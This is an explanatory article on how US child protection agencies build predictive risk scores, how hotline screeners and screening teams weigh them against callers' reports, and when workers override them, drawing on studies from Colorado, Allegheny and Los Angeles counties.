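# How frontline social workers use risk scores and complexity flags

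## How reports of child maltreatment are handled, and what risk scores and flags add

Child protection agencies are public bodies that take reports of suspected child abuse and neglect, decide which to investigate, and can ask a court to remove a child from home. States and counties run them in the United States, where nearly all the field research on this subject comes from. The US agencies received 4.365 million reports in the fiscal year that ended in September 2024 and accepted 47.1% of them for an investigation or a milder response, according to Child Welfare Monitor's *Child Maltreatment 2024* (2026), a commentary on the federal figures. An agency that passes over a report may leave a child in danger, but a needless investigation is intrusive and often stigmatising for the family.

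Over the past decade, some agencies have begun to give their staff predictive risk models, which are statistical models trained on past cases. A model uses administrative records to produce a risk score, a number that ranks a child or family by the predicted chance of some later event, usually placement in foster care. Staff weigh the score alongside the caller's account, the case record and their own professional judgement. Most American agencies still have no such model and rely on checklists that workers fill in by hand, according to *Modernizing Child Welfare Technologies and Tools* (2026), an issue brief from the federal Administration for Children and Families.

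### From the phone call to the courtroom

Procedures vary from place to place, but *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) describes in detail how one large county in the western United States handles reports. About three quarters of reports there come from people legally required to report, such as teachers, doctors and police officers. A hotline worker takes the call and writes down what the caller says. That account and anything workers have previously written about the family make up the narrative. The narrative differs from the case system's coded fields, which hold the dates and menu choices that a computer can count.

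A hotline supervisor then reads the report. The supervisor sends urgent reports, such as an infant seen locked in a car, straight to a caseworker on duty or to the police, and redirects calls that have nothing to do with maltreatment. Roughly a quarter of all calls don't meet the conditions for a team discussion (such as a child under six in the home or several recent reports), and the supervisor decides those with a colleague. The remaining calls go to a screening team.

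Screening is the decision whether to investigate a report (screen it in) or not (screen it out). In this county, a supervisor and up to three caseworkers decide together in a one-hour session that covers up to four reports, which leaves about fifteen minutes per family when there are four. They all sign up for sessions several times a month on top of their ordinary work. They have the report's narrative, the state's record of earlier reports and their outcomes, and any criminal or family-court history. They can screen the report out, send it to an informal assessment track, or open a formal investigation. If they screen it in, they also choose whether a caseworker must see the child within three days or within five.

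*Better Together* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial of a risk score in a Colorado county. The teams there are bigger, with about six members, and meet on weekday mornings. One member searches a database while another types the main points into a shared document, and they talk until they all agree. They screen in about 30% of reports.

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, does not use a team. A call screener, who takes or reviews the report, makes a recommendation, and a supervisor approves the decision. State law requires an investigation to begin within 24 hours when the allegation is abuse or severe neglect. Such allegations made up 17% of the county's reports in 2015, according to Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2019), a collection of technical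 papers and evaluations. The screener and supervisor have discretion over all other reports, and they can send someone to visit the family before deciding. County staff screened out 52% of these discretionary reports between 2010 and 2016.

Families often never learn about a report that stops at screening. When a report goes further, the family meets a caseworker, the social worker who investigates or follows the case. In both western counties, the caseworker has 60 days to visit the home, talk to the child, the parents and the person who made the report, complete written safety and risk assessments, and decide whether the evidence supports the allegation. On the formal track, a finding against a parent usually goes on a state registry, which can bar the parent from certain jobs.

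Throughout these weeks a supervisor oversees the caseworker, often along with many other investigations. Los Angeles County opened about 30,000 investigations in 2025. Its workforce had turned over quickly by 2020, when one supervisor told researchers that the county had hired 3,000 workers in four years and that the supervisors were very young as well. Putnam-Hornstein, Vaithianathan and colleagues (2022) write in *Los Angeles County Risk Stratification Model* that a missed conversation or a failure to schedule a medical check is a minor lapse in most investigations but disastrous in a few, and that the supervisor needs to know early which few.

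Removal is the last step, and the agency cannot remove a child without a court hearing, at which the parties have lawyers. The child may then go to relatives or into foster care. Removal is uncommon, and about 2% of the 4,681 children in the Colorado trial were removed from home during its 17 months, though the 4,681 include reported children whom no caseworker visited.

### Checklist, score, flag and default rule

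Checklists are the oldest aid in wide use, and the most common checklist system is Structured Decision Making (SDM), which has a separate form for each stage of a case. *Using the SDM Model at Each Decision Point* (2022), by Evident Change, the organisation behind the system, pairs each form with one question. Workers use the intake form to decide whether to investigate, the safety form to decide whether the child can stay at home for now, and the risk form to estimate how likely the family is to come back to the agency's attention. Later forms cover services, reunification and closing the case. The worker answers standard items, each answer adds or subtracts points, and the total indicates a level of risk.

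Haim and Vaithianathan object that agencies in many states use the same point values without checking them against local cases. ACF is harsher and describes manual tools as slow, prone to error and barely predictive. Both have a stake in predictive risk models, since Vaithianathan builds them and ACF has awarded $6 million to ten jurisdictions to try them. Evident Change also has a stake. It has published a paper on how models and structured forms can complement each other, which Hanusa (2026) announced to researchers in the field in *new paper on predictive risk modeling and structured assessment tools*. Even if its scoring is poor, a checklist has one practical merit. The worker fills it in with today's report in hand, so that report counts towards the result, whereas some computed scores leave it out.

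Getting a computed score takes the worker almost no effort. The software finds the agency's existing records on the people named in the report and returns a number as part of the worker's normal routine. The best-known example is the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which Allegheny County introduced in August 2016 and rebuilt in December 2018. It draws on an unusually broad data warehouse, which holds records from the county jail, juvenile probation, public welfare and behavioural health services as well as child protection.

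Civil rights complaints about the tool followed an Associated Press investigation, and by January 2023 the Justice Department was scrutinising the tool, according to an Associated Press report carried by WESA (2023), a Pittsburgh radio station. The county replied that the evidence pointed to smaller racial disparities in screening and that staff make the final decisions, according to Route Fifty's *HHS wants states to use more predictive analytics in child welfare* (2026). In 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss a lawsuit by a disabled couple whose child the county had removed. The family's lawyers allege that a caseworker told the parents, "The machine has labeled you as high-risk," according to NCCPR (2026), an advocacy group that campaigns against such tools. The suit names only people as defendants. In late October 2026 the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' web page *Allegheny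 Family Screening Tool* still described staff using the tool to decide how to respond to reports.

A complexity flag is a yes-or-no result from the same kind of model, used at a later stage to show supervisors which open investigations to watch more closely. Los Angeles County, which first called its flag "complex risk" and then "Enhanced Support", flags the top tenth of investigations by score, provided that one of the children is ten or younger. The flag can affect how well staff carry out an investigation but not whether they open one, because that decision has already been made.

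A default rule influences the decision more strongly than a score alone. When a score in Allegheny County is high enough, the screening software preselects "screen in" and a supervisor who disagrees has to change it, as supervisors regularly do, according to *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024), from the county's Department of Human Services. A decision that departs from the score or its default rule is called an override.

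### How a score is built

Developers start with old cases whose outcomes they know. For the Colorado trial county, they used about 500,000 records from 2010 to 2014, from that county and others in the state. Each record covers one child in one report, so a report that names three children produces three records. For each record, the developers reconstruct what the databases would have shown on the day of the call, then note whether the child entered foster care within the next two years.

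The information from the databases becomes a list of features, or numerical variables. The Los Angeles model has 292. Of these, 109 cover earlier allegations, 58 cover the age and other characteristics of the people on the report, 43 cover the present report, 33 cover earlier placements, 25 cover earlier cases, and 24 cover other conditions and history. The Allegheny list includes how many reports named the child in the past 90, 365 and 548 days, how many months a parent spent in the county jail in the past year, and whether Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes, paid for the birth.

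The developers then fit a logistic regression, a formula that turns the features into a probability. If *p* is the chance of placement and *x*₁ to *x*ₖ are the features, the formula is

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + … + *b*ₖ*x*ₖ

and fitting it means finding the weights *b* that best match what happened to the children in the old cases. With several hundred features, many of them near-duplicates, an ordinary fit would pick up accidents of the data. All of these agencies therefore use a variant called LASSO. It adds a penalty, λ(|*b*₁| + … + |*b*ₖ|), to the quantity that the fitting procedure minimises. Every weight now has a cost, so a feature that contributes little ends up with a weight of exactly zero and drops out. A larger λ prunes harder. In Los Angeles the team tried 100 values of λ, each time fitting the model on nine tenths of the training records and testing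 it on the remaining tenth, in rotation.

In earlier California work, a random forest, which averages many decision trees, had reached an accuracy of 0.84 on the measure explained below, against 0.83 for LASSO. The Los Angeles team preferred LASSO because it was easier to deploy and interpret during the pilot. But Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues warn against interpreting its weights one at a time. The features overlap so much that a large weight on one may only mean that LASSO dropped another that overlaps with it, so a supervisor cannot safely use the weights to explain why a family scored high.

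Finally, the software sorts the probabilities into bands. Los Angeles uses 10, while Allegheny and the two western counties use 20, from 1 for the children least likely to enter care to 20 for the most likely. When a report involves several children, the Colorado screen lists a score for each and displays the highest most prominently.

| | Colorado trial county | Other western county | Los Angeles County | Allegheny County |
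|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where staff use it | Screening team | Screening team | Supervision of open investigations | Call screening |
| Features | Several hundred | 460 | 292 | Hundreds |
| Current allegation | Left out | Left out | Coded category | Coded category |
| Bands | 20 | 20 | 10 | 20 |
| AUC | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.72 in 2019 |

### How to read a score

In the Colorado trial county, the predicted risk was not proportional to the score. The predicted chance that a child would enter care within two years was less than 0.5% at a score of 1, 14% at 15 and 48% at 20, the highest score. So the model predicted that most children scoring 15, and slightly more than half of those scoring 20, would not enter care.

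The steps between scores are also very unequal. The predicted chance rises by about 14 percentage points between scores of 1 and 15, and by another 34 between 15 and 20. A team that treats 15 and 20 as close together misses most of the difference between them. The Colorado screen showed the percentage in a bottom corner, and workers knew that the scale was uneven. But Grimon and Mills found that workers appear to have used only the score from 1 to 20 in their discussions, which is understandable with a few minutes per family. As a result, they hardly discussed the percentage, which is what the model estimates.

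How well a model ranks children is separate from what any one score means. The usual measure of ranking is the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the model ranked a randomly chosen child who later entered foster care above a randomly chosen child who did not. Random ranking gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

The AUC differs from the percentage of cases classified correctly, because classifying a child as "will be placed" or "will not" requires a cut-off score, and the AUC involves no cut-off. The two are easy to confuse. In their July 2026 addendum, *Los Angeles County Risk Stratification Model*, the model's developers, Putnam-Hornstein, Vaithianathan and colleagues (2026), mistakenly write that an AUC of 0.830 means that the model classified outcomes correctly in 83% of test cases.

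For an uncommon event, the share of correct predictions is a poor guide to a model's usefulness. In the county's test data, 13.8% of children entered care within two years, so a rule that predicted "no placement" for every child would be right 86.2% of the time. Its AUC would be 0.5, because it ranks no child above another. With a cut-off at the top tenth of scores, the model would mark about 99 of every 1,000 children, of whom 56 entered care and 43 did not. Another 82 children entered care unmarked. The model would therefore make about 125 errors and be right roughly 88% of the time, barely better than the rule. Yet the marked children entered care at about six times the rate of the others (57% against 9%), which a supervisor with limited time would want to know.

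The table also does not show that the Los Angeles model is better made than the Colorado one, because the two models were tested on different children and given different inputs, and both differences affect the AUC. The Los Angeles developers trained and tested their model only on reports that staff had already screened in, and they included the category of the current allegation as an input.

### Why foster care placement is a disputed target

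Everything above concerns the chance of placement, which is not the same as harm. Placement in foster care depends on what happened at home, but also on a caseworker noticing, a supervisor agreeing and a judge consenting. A model trained on placements reflects all of these. If staff in the past removed children more readily from poor, Black or disabled families than from others in the same circumstances, the model will accurately predict more removals for those families. Critics of the Allegheny tool fear that using historical data will automate old inequalities in this way. The data can also understate harm, because a child who suffered at home for years without anyone stepping in is recorded only as not having been placed.

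The developers of the Allegheny tool wanted to predict the underlying risk to a child if the agency did nothing. Measuring that would have required a set of reported families whom the agency then left alone for two years. No such data exist, so they considered substitutes. Deaths and near-deaths are objective, but only 21 children in their data had suffered one more than 50 days after an earlier report (staff had screened out ten of those reports). Confirmed findings of maltreatment had no very meaningful definition for most of the county's reports. A further report to the hotline depends on who chooses to call. They first chose to predict a new report if staff screened the family out and a placement if staff screened it in, while the second version of the tool predicts placement.

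In Los Angeles, the argument for predicting placement came partly from community members and other stakeholders outside the agency, who preferred an outcome that involved lawyers and a judge to one left largely to a caseworker's discretion. That preference is reasonable, though the court only sees the families whom the agency brings to it. The Los Angeles team also checked its model for fairness. Among children scored in the top tenth, similar shares of Black, Hispanic and White children went on to enter care (58%, 56% and 53%). This tests whether the model predicts placement equally well for each group but not whether the placements themselves were fair, as the team acknowledges.

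Hospital records provide better evidence because child protection workers do not control them. Grimon and Mills obtained hospital data that the Colorado developers had never seen and looked at children whose scores had been hidden from the screening teams. Children with higher scores later had more hospital visits of the kinds associated with maltreatment, and this pattern was consistent across the main racial, gender and income groups. This suggests that the score reflects more than agency habit. However, the 48% at score 20 is still a chance of removal, and nobody has worked out the corresponding chance of injury. Allegheny County obscures this difference by stating on its web page that its score estimates the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm within two years".

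### What the worker has that the model lacks

The Colorado model does not use the current allegation to calculate the score. It counts the allegations in earlier reports, and most of its predictive power comes from the household's past dealings with child protection. The model in the other western county also leaves out the current allegation, and Haim and Vaithianathan describe this omission as deliberate. The models also exclude race, ethnicity and disability.

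The legal test for screening concerns what the caller reports, but the score in these two counties includes none of that information. Two cases from the Colorado training sessions show why this matters. A child with no history and a clear allegation of sexual abuse may get a low score, but state law still requires an investigation. A child from a family with a long record will probably score high, but the team should not investigate if the new call describes nothing that legally counts as abuse or neglect. The Los Angeles and Allegheny models partly address this by including the category of the allegation, such as neglect or physical abuse, but the category cannot distinguish between two neglect reports of very different severity.

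The Allegheny developers chose to predict long-run risk because screeners already concentrate on the allegation, and they reasoned that such a score would lead screeners to consider the wider history. A hospital doctor treating an acute episode might similarly want to know the patient's chance of readmission. The Colorado hospital data support this reasoning in one respect. Children with above-median scores visited emergency rooms more often over the years, but around the time of the report the lower-scoring children visited about as often, so the two groups can look alike when a team has to decide.

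Grimon and Mills express this idea in a simple model. A child has a true risk *r*, and the team perceives *m* = *r* + *ε*, where *ε* is noise from sources such as a misread file, a forgotten sibling or a caller who exaggerates. Because *m* is noisy, a sensible team estimates the risk as (1 − *γ*)*α* + *γm*, where *α* is the average risk among reported children and *γ* is the share of the variation in *m* that comes from real differences between children. If noise and real differences contribute equally to that variation, *γ* is one half, and the team's best estimate is midway between the average risk and the risk it perceives. If the variance of the noise is then halved, *γ* rises to two thirds. In this model, the score helps by making the team's view of each child less noisy, and the team does not have to follow it. The model also assumes that workers combine evidence sensibly, which has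 to be checked by observation.

Researchers use "appropriate reliance" to mean following a tool when it is right and departing from it when it is wrong. This is hard to apply to a single family. If a child with a score of 20 never enters care, the score was not wrong, because it means a 52% chance of that outcome. A high rate of agreement with the score doesn't show appropriate reliance either, since a worker who always followed the score would have perfect agreement but add nothing. Researchers have to judge reliance over many cases and against what later happened to the children.

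Complementarity is the stronger condition in which people using a tool do better than either the people or the tool alone. To establish it, a researcher needs to compare, on the same measure, the results of workers without the score, workers with it, and decisions based on the score alone. That last result is difficult to get because no agency in these studies makes decisions by score alone. Grimon and Mills, who report complementarity in Colorado, had to estimate it.

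## Weighing a risk score against the report and the case record

Researchers need to see many decisions to judge whether staff rely on a risk score appropriately, but they can observe how staff use it in a single decision. They have sat beside call screeners in Allegheny County and studied recordings of screening teams in Colorado. In both places, staff had to make a yes-or-no decision using a caller's account of the present and a score that summarised the family's past.

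### How a screening meeting runs

In the Colorado trial county, discussion of a report starts when someone reads the caller's account aloud. Members also look up the family's history, including any criminal justice contact. The supervisor then usually opens each child's risk score and reads it to the group. Grimon and Mills place this step before the deliberation, so members hear the score before they decide.

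The team also has an agency guide that sorts allegations by seriousness. Child abandonment, a broken bone and any allegation of sexual abuse within the family go on the high-risk track, while threatened physical abuse and educational neglect go on a lower-priority one. The guide dates from 2015, years before the county had a risk score, and no rule converts a score into a decision.

Douglas County, a wealthy outer suburb of Denver, has a similar tool, but staff there look at the score later. *Implementing a Child Welfare Decision Aide in Douglas County* (Vaithianathan, Dinh and colleagues, 2019), the developers' own report, describes the procedure. At least one supervisor and two caseworkers discuss each report in what Colorado calls a RED team, for "read, evaluate, direct". They go through the history and the new report, reach a decision, and only then look at the score. The software relies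 on an overnight matching of records, so the score comes too late to inform an urgent response.

The county chose this order after a four-week test. Teams opened the score at the start of the discussion in the early weeks and after a preliminary decision in the later ones. Seeing the score early could save time and make teams less likely to read the evidence in light of their first impression. But staff worried that teams that saw a high score first would screen the family in without further thought.

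Showing the score late also has a drawback. The team has already decided by then, so if the score conflicts with that decision, somebody has to reopen the argument. This may explain part of what researchers later saw in Douglas County.

Farley, Loper and colleagues (2023) describe the same broad routine at two unnamed county agencies in *A Case Study of Algorithmic Decision-Making in Child Welfare Agencies*. Their conference abstract is based on 26 interviews, seven observations and a round of focus groups. Supervisors opened the score in a team meeting, and the team compared it with the referral and the family's history. Staff found the score a compelling extra source of information but complained that it often didn't fit what the caller had reported or what the law required of them.

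### Two training cases

The Colorado trial county anticipated that complaint with the two training cases described earlier, in which the score and the law support opposite decisions. Adding numbers to those cases shows how a team could combine the score with the caller's account.

The team must investigate a clear allegation of sexual abuse whatever the child's risk score. This applies even to a child with no history and a score of 1, which means the predicted chance of entering care is below 0.5%.

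The score isn't wrong here. It describes all reported children with similar records, whatever their callers said. The team has heard what this caller said, so it should update the figure. In terms of odds, the rule is

odds after hearing the allegation = odds from the score × *L*

where *L* is how many times more common such an allegation is among children who later enter care than among children with similar records who do not. Nobody has published values of *L* for these counties, so take 20 purely as an illustration. The odds rise from 0.5/99.5 to about 0.10, which is a chance of roughly 9%.

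A child from a family with a long record might have a score of 20, which corresponds to a 48% chance of placement, even when the new report describes nothing that counts as abuse or neglect. Such a report should lower the estimate. If reports like this are a fifth as common among children who later enter care as among those who don't, the odds fall from 48/52 to about 0.18, a chance of roughly 16%.

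With these invented numbers, the second child is still more likely than the first to enter care, yet the team must investigate the first report and should not investigate the second. The legal test is therefore not a risk threshold, and a more accurate score would not change that. The score can affect the decision only when the account might meet the legal definition and the team has some discretion, which is the case for a great many reports.

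A team can screen a report out and still suggest help. In one set of notes from the trial county, the team recorded scores of 8, 2 and 1 for three children, wrote that the allegation did not meet the criteria and that there were no marks or bruises, and suggested voluntary help from a community programme.

### Forty-one recorded meetings

*How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) gives the closest view of teams at work. It studies Douglas County soon after the county introduced its tool in 2019. The county was running a trial that randomly determined whether a team could see the scores, and it videotaped 52 meetings, 41 of which produced usable recordings. The transcripts cover 207 reports, about five per meeting.

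Research assistants coded how long each team spent on each stage. The researchers sorted workers' remarks into themes twice, independently, and settled their differences with written memos. They then tested statistically whether higher scores went with more decisions to investigate.

Teams spent about 12 minutes on a report, though some reports took one minute and one took 40. On average, they spent three minutes on the history, four and a half on the new report and just under three on the initial deliberation. That left less than two minutes for everything else, including the score. The quick decisions concerned families with no history and allegations that clearly fell short of the threshold. Most reports were less clear. Callers left out key details, parents in the middle of a divorce accused each other, and long family histories made it hard to tell what was relevant to the new allegation.

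When the score agreed with the team's decision, workers noted this and went on to the next report. One said that a low score "sounds about right". The researchers never saw anyone question a score that agreed with the team. This is a weakness in the routine. The score largely summarizes the family's child protection history, which the team has just read, so the two judgments are not independent and their agreement is less informative than it seems.

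Scores in the middle of the scale frustrated workers because the team can't postpone its decision and these scores didn't seem to support either choice. One team was undecided about a complicated report, opened the score, found an 8 and learned nothing from it. One worker called a 12 "a very neutral number for me", and another called such scores "useless".

At the time, children in Douglas County with scores below 9 had less than a 5% chance of placement within two years, and even those with a score of 20 had a 35% chance. Yet workers treated the midpoint of the scale as even odds. The screen displayed the percentages, but in the transcripts the workers discussed only the score, as they did in the other Colorado county. Eiermann and colleagues suggest that workers may not have found the percentages meaningful because they differ so little across the middle of the scale. That would justify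 ignoring the difference between an 8 and a 10, but not treating either as even odds.

Workers paid more attention to very high and very low scores, and most of all to scores that surprised them. Some teams made a game of guessing the score before opening it. In one exchange, a worker guessed 8 and learned the score was 15. A colleague asked whether the family had much history and was told it wasn't too bad. The worker decided to "stick with 8".

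### How teams explained disagreement

As in that exchange, when a score conflicted with a team's judgment, the workers usually looked for what was wrong with the score and kept their decision. Their explanations varied in quality. A good reason for discounting a score has to be both true of the model and relevant to the family.

Many workers objected that the tool relied too heavily on the past. One team planned to investigate because a child had been hurt in a fight with the mother. A worker said that without the family's earlier records the score "would be a 1", since the model did not use the new injury. The worker was right that the injury could not affect the score, and a team that discounts a low score for this reason is following the training.

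The argument is weaker for setting aside a high score. Another team screened out a child with a score of 19 because the concerns were "from the past" and the agency had already investigated them. But the developers trained the model on families with old and often investigated concerns, so the prediction already reflects the age of the concerns. Children with scores like that one still entered care at a high rate.

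Before the launch in Douglas County, Vaithianathan and colleagues calculated scores for reports from 2016 and early 2017. Staff had screened out more than 40% of the children who would have scored 20, and 27% of those screened out were reported again and entered care within two years. Staff had screened in 46% of the children who would have scored 1, and 0.3% of those screened in entered care. So when a team screens out a child who scores 20, often no placement follows, but the risk is much higher than with a typical family.

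Other explanations rested on guesses about what the model counted. Workers thought it was especially sensitive to alcohol, sexual abuse and young children. In one case the parents had reportedly "been sober for two weeks", and the team decided that the score was too high, "probably because of the alcohol". Drinking described only in the new report could not have raised the score. Several workers also expected a parent's criminal record to raise the score. The teams could see court records, but the Douglas model didn't use them, so it would be a mistake to discount a score because of an old drink-driving charge.

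These mistakes are easy to understand. Staff had a three-hour training session that covered what the score left out but not the technical details. Some admitted they had not read the training materials, and one took a high score to mean simply that "there's a lot of risk factors".

The best explanations used specific facts about the family. One team thought old allegations against a biological parent had inflated a score, because the child did not stay overnight with that parent and the new report concerned a step-parent. Teams also judged how far to trust the caller. They generally believed doctors and police officers, and were warier of adults going through a divorce and of very young children.

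In four cases, workers defended screening out a report by saying that the family was already in touch with social workers or that the parents had a referral to a substance abuse counsellor. These reasons concern the decision, not the score. State rules let a caseworker take up new concerns within an assessment that is already open, so a child can be at high risk and still not need a second investigation.

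Eiermann and colleagues found only two reports in which a high score changed the outcome. In one, the team had decided to screen out an allegation of physical abuse because it lacked crucial details. After seeing a score of 16, a worker reconsidered the child's lacerations, which might have been scratches, but nobody could rule out abuse. In the other, the team had set aside an allegation of sexual abuse because the child already had an open referral. After seeing a score of 20, a worker said "I don't feel comfortable", and the team messaged the colleagues handling the open referral to propose a single investigation. Neither score added facts about the allegation, but each made the team less willing to accept a doubt it already had.

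Two changes are few, but dividing them by 207 would not give a valid rate, because only some of those reports came with a score. The transcripts may also miss less obvious effects, such as a worker arguing differently because they expect a high score, before anyone opens it. One team worried that a supervisor would reverse its decision to screen out "because of the score", and the county planned to have managers review high-scoring reports that teams wanted to screen out.

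The statistical test provides only limited evidence about whether teams used the score. Each extra point multiplied the odds of an investigation by about 0.98, which is close to no relationship, but the estimate is imprecise. Over ten points, the data are compatible with the odds being anywhere from about 0.4 to 1.8 times as high. Even a weak relationship would not prove that teams ignored the score. Their decisions depend mainly on the current allegation, which the score leaves out, so the odds of an investigation might barely change with the score even if a team used it well.

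The study covers one prosperous county in the early days of one tool, and the workers knew they were on camera. Douglas County has since updated the tool and changed how its teams meet. Still, recordings of actual deliberations are better evidence than workers' later recollections. The researchers found no organised or principled resistance, which suggests that the staff did not resent the tool. Workers opened the score when the procedure required it and mostly kept to what they had already decided.

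### What Allegheny call screeners said in 2017 and 2022

Two older studies cover Allegheny County, where call screeners and supervisors decide without a team. Both describe past practice, and the earlier one examines the first version of the tool.

Hornby Zeller Associates' *Allegheny County Predictive Risk Modeling Tool Implementation* (2018) includes a survey of call screeners from spring 2017, less than a year after the tool launched. Of the 18 who answered, 13 (72%) said a score occasionally seemed inaccurate given what they had learned about the family, and two more said this happened more often. Nine (50%) were confident that the tool assessed risk accurately. With only 18 respondents, two different answers would shift either percentage by 11 points.

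A member of the county's quality and analytics staff pointed out that screeners normally use "risk" to mean imminent danger of serious harm, while the tool predicted events over a longer period. A screener who hears about a minor incident and sees a high score may therefore mistakenly conclude that the tool has failed. One screener complained that the score often had "nothing to do with what is actually going on".

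In the survey, half the screeners told a supervisor when a score looked wrong, and three went back to the records. But just over 60% rarely or never searched further after a high score, mostly because they had already searched. Three who didn't use the tool said they had settled on a recommendation before running it. This is much like the pattern in Douglas County. In rehearsals that the developers held there before the launch, however, staff strongly agreed that scores led them to look beyond the allegation and consider the family's history. People may well think differently about a score in a rehearsal than at the end of a routine search.

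For *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022) studied how staff used the Allegheny tool about five years after its launch. They interviewed nine call screeners and four supervisors and observed most of them at work, watching screeners make seven recommendations and supervisors make 14 decisions with the tool. Staff said they decided whether to override a score mainly based on the details of the allegation and the circumstances in which the caller made it.

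In custody disputes, for example, separated parents sometimes report each other repeatedly, which raises the family's score. A screener who has spoken to the people involved may conclude that the reports are retaliation, a motive missing from the model's data, and that the child is not in danger. This correction is plausible, but parents in a bitter dispute can also be telling the truth, and interviews cannot establish how often the screeners judged correctly.

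Other corrections relied on specific facts about the family. In one case the score seemed high because the records included a father who the screener knew was in jail and had no contact with the child. In another, staff screened in a low-scoring report because of worrying details about a relative who was visiting the child, and the model had no record of the visit. One screener set aside a parent's criminal history after seeing no offenses in the decade since. The county had added the allegation category to the model in 2018 at workers' request, but the category could convey little of this information.

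Allegheny staff also tried to guess the score, and one recalled that they used to "gamble on what this score's gonna be". Some also experimented, running the tool with and without a family member to see how much that person's records changed the score. They did this because the county had deliberately told them little about the model, fearing they would adjust the inputs to get the score they wanted.

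In the 2017 survey, 94% of screeners said they understood what the score predicted, and 89% said they understood the data behind it. Kawakami and colleagues later found that most staff they met knew very little about what data the tool used and were often surprised by its scores. Staff turnover and the new version of the tool may explain some of the difference. People may also learn what a score means without learning to recognize when it is misleading.

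### What the narrative adds

In all of these settings, workers defended their own judgement mainly by saying that the narrative contains information that coded data lack. Two relevant studies compare caseworkers' notes with checklists that people fill in by hand, so their findings don't carry over directly to a score that software computes from administrative records.

*Beyond Predictive Algorithms in Child Welfare* (Moon, Saxena and colleagues, 2024) summarises a study by Devansh Saxena and colleagues, which found that risk ratings did not match the risks described in caseworkers' notes about the same families. The ratings represented risk as a fixed quantity, while the notes showed it rising and falling as circumstances changed. This is good evidence that a rating leaves things out, but the mismatch alone doesn't show that the notes are more accurate.

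Moon and colleagues then tested whether the notes could predict which children would be back with their parents when the service ended. They worked with a Midwestern agency that helps parents get their children back, and obtained the notes and outcomes for 277 families. More than 80% of the children had returned. For comparison, they used two standard forms, one in which parents rate their own attitudes to parenting and one in which caseworkers rate how the family is functioning.

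The notes averaged about 3,300 words per family, so the researchers condensed them with a topic model, which finds groups of words that tend to appear together and describes each document by how much of it belongs to each group. This reduced each family's notes to 19 numbers, for topics such as arranging visits, leaving phone messages and finding furniture. The researchers then trained models on the notes, the forms or both, and tested them on families held back from training. The counts below follow from the rates they published for one type of model, a random forest.

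| Information used | Children not returned whom the model identified | Returned children whom it wrongly marked | Accuracy | Accuracy of always predicting a return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parents' form | 1 of 6 | 1 of 38 | 86% | 86% |
| Caseworkers' form | 1 of 11 | 3 of 56 | 81% | 84% |
| Notes, as 19 topics | 5 of 14 | 16 of 70 | 70% | 83% |
| Parents' form and notes | 0 of 6 | 1 of 38 | 84% | 86% |

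Predictions from the forms were no more accurate than always predicting a return, although their accuracy figures look respectable. The model based on notes identified a larger share of the children who did not go home, but it also raised many more false alarms. It marked 21 of the 84 test families and was right in five cases. Picking 21 families at random would have found three or four on average, so the notes model did little better than chance. Combining the notes with the forms did not help.

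So adding notes did not make these outcomes predictable, at least in this form and with so few families. But the test is weak evidence of how useful a narrative is to someone who reads it. A topic model ignores word order. It could treat a note that the caseworker saw no safety concerns almost the same as a note reporting serious ones, and a parent who stopped drinking almost the same as one who started again. The Colorado and Allegheny workers relied on these details. The notes also came from families already receiving help, and the outcome depended on caseworkers and courts, so the study did not test whether a caller's account helps a screening team to recognise a child in danger.

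Moon and colleagues give other reasons for caution about the notes. Caseworkers choose what to write down, and they leave out some things, such as details of a criminal investigation, for legal reasons. When caseworkers at this agency drove children to visits, some recorded how the children felt and others recorded the logistics. Moon and colleagues conclude that neither the forms nor the notes are suitable for predicting what will happen to a family, and that notes are better used in bulk to study how an agency works.

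A language model takes account of word order and negation, so it could use much of the information lost in the 19 topics. It would still depend on what the caseworker or hotline worker chose to record. The text may also be unavailable. In the Colorado trial county, the text of new reports never reached the state servers that calculated the scores, so the developers could not have used it.

Eiermann and colleagues leave open how teams would respond to a tool that analyses the narrative. With such a tool, workers could no longer discount a score because it leaves out the new allegation, and they would need to know how the tool had interpreted the caller's account. Agreement between the team and the score would also mean less than it does now, because both would be based on the same few paragraphs from the hotline.

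## Deciding when to depart from the score

Workers who set a score aside usually have a reason, and some of those reasons are good, but this doesn't show whether they set aside the right scores. Agencies can most easily measure how often their staff agree with the score, but agreement is a very poor measure of how well staff rely on it.

### Why agreement is a poor measure

Suppose a score comes with a recommendation to investigate or not, and the recommendation is right for 80 of every 100 reports. A team that overrides exactly the 20 wrong recommendations makes 100 right decisions. A team that overrides 20 at random will, on average, reverse 16 right recommendations and four wrong ones, so it ends with 80 − 16 + 4 = 68 right decisions.

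| | Overrides | Overrides that are right | Agreement with the score | Right decisions out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always follow the score | 0 | None | 100% | 80 |
| Override only the errors | 20 | 20 | 80% | 100 |
| Override at random | 20 | About 4 | 80% | About 68 |

Suppose a risk score for a yes-or-no decision is right 80% of the time, and two teams each follow it in 80% of cases. One team overrides the score only when it is wrong, so all its decisions are right. The other overrides it at random, so only about a fifth of its overrides are right, and it would make more correct decisions by always following the score. Overriding increases the number of correct decisions only if more than half of the overrides are right.

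That calculation treats all mistakes as equally bad, which few people in child protection would accept. Suppose that missing a child in danger is four times as bad as a needless investigation. Overriding a low score to open an investigation is then worthwhile if the override is right more than one time in five, while overriding a high score to close a report is worthwhile only if it is right more than four times in five. An agency could reasonably want many overrides of low scores and few of high ones, but a single agreement rate counts both kinds together.

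In real screening, nobody knows which scores are the 20 errors. To judge overrides, a researcher needs independent evidence that a particular score was wrong, and Allegheny County produced such evidence by accident.

### Allegheny's default to investigate

The first version of the Allegheny tool predicted both new reports and placements, so each child had two scores. The screen displayed only the family's highest score. If any child's placement score was 18 or more, the software preselected "screen in". The screen could therefore show a 20 without "screen in" being preselected, because the 20 might be a child's score for a new report rather than placement.

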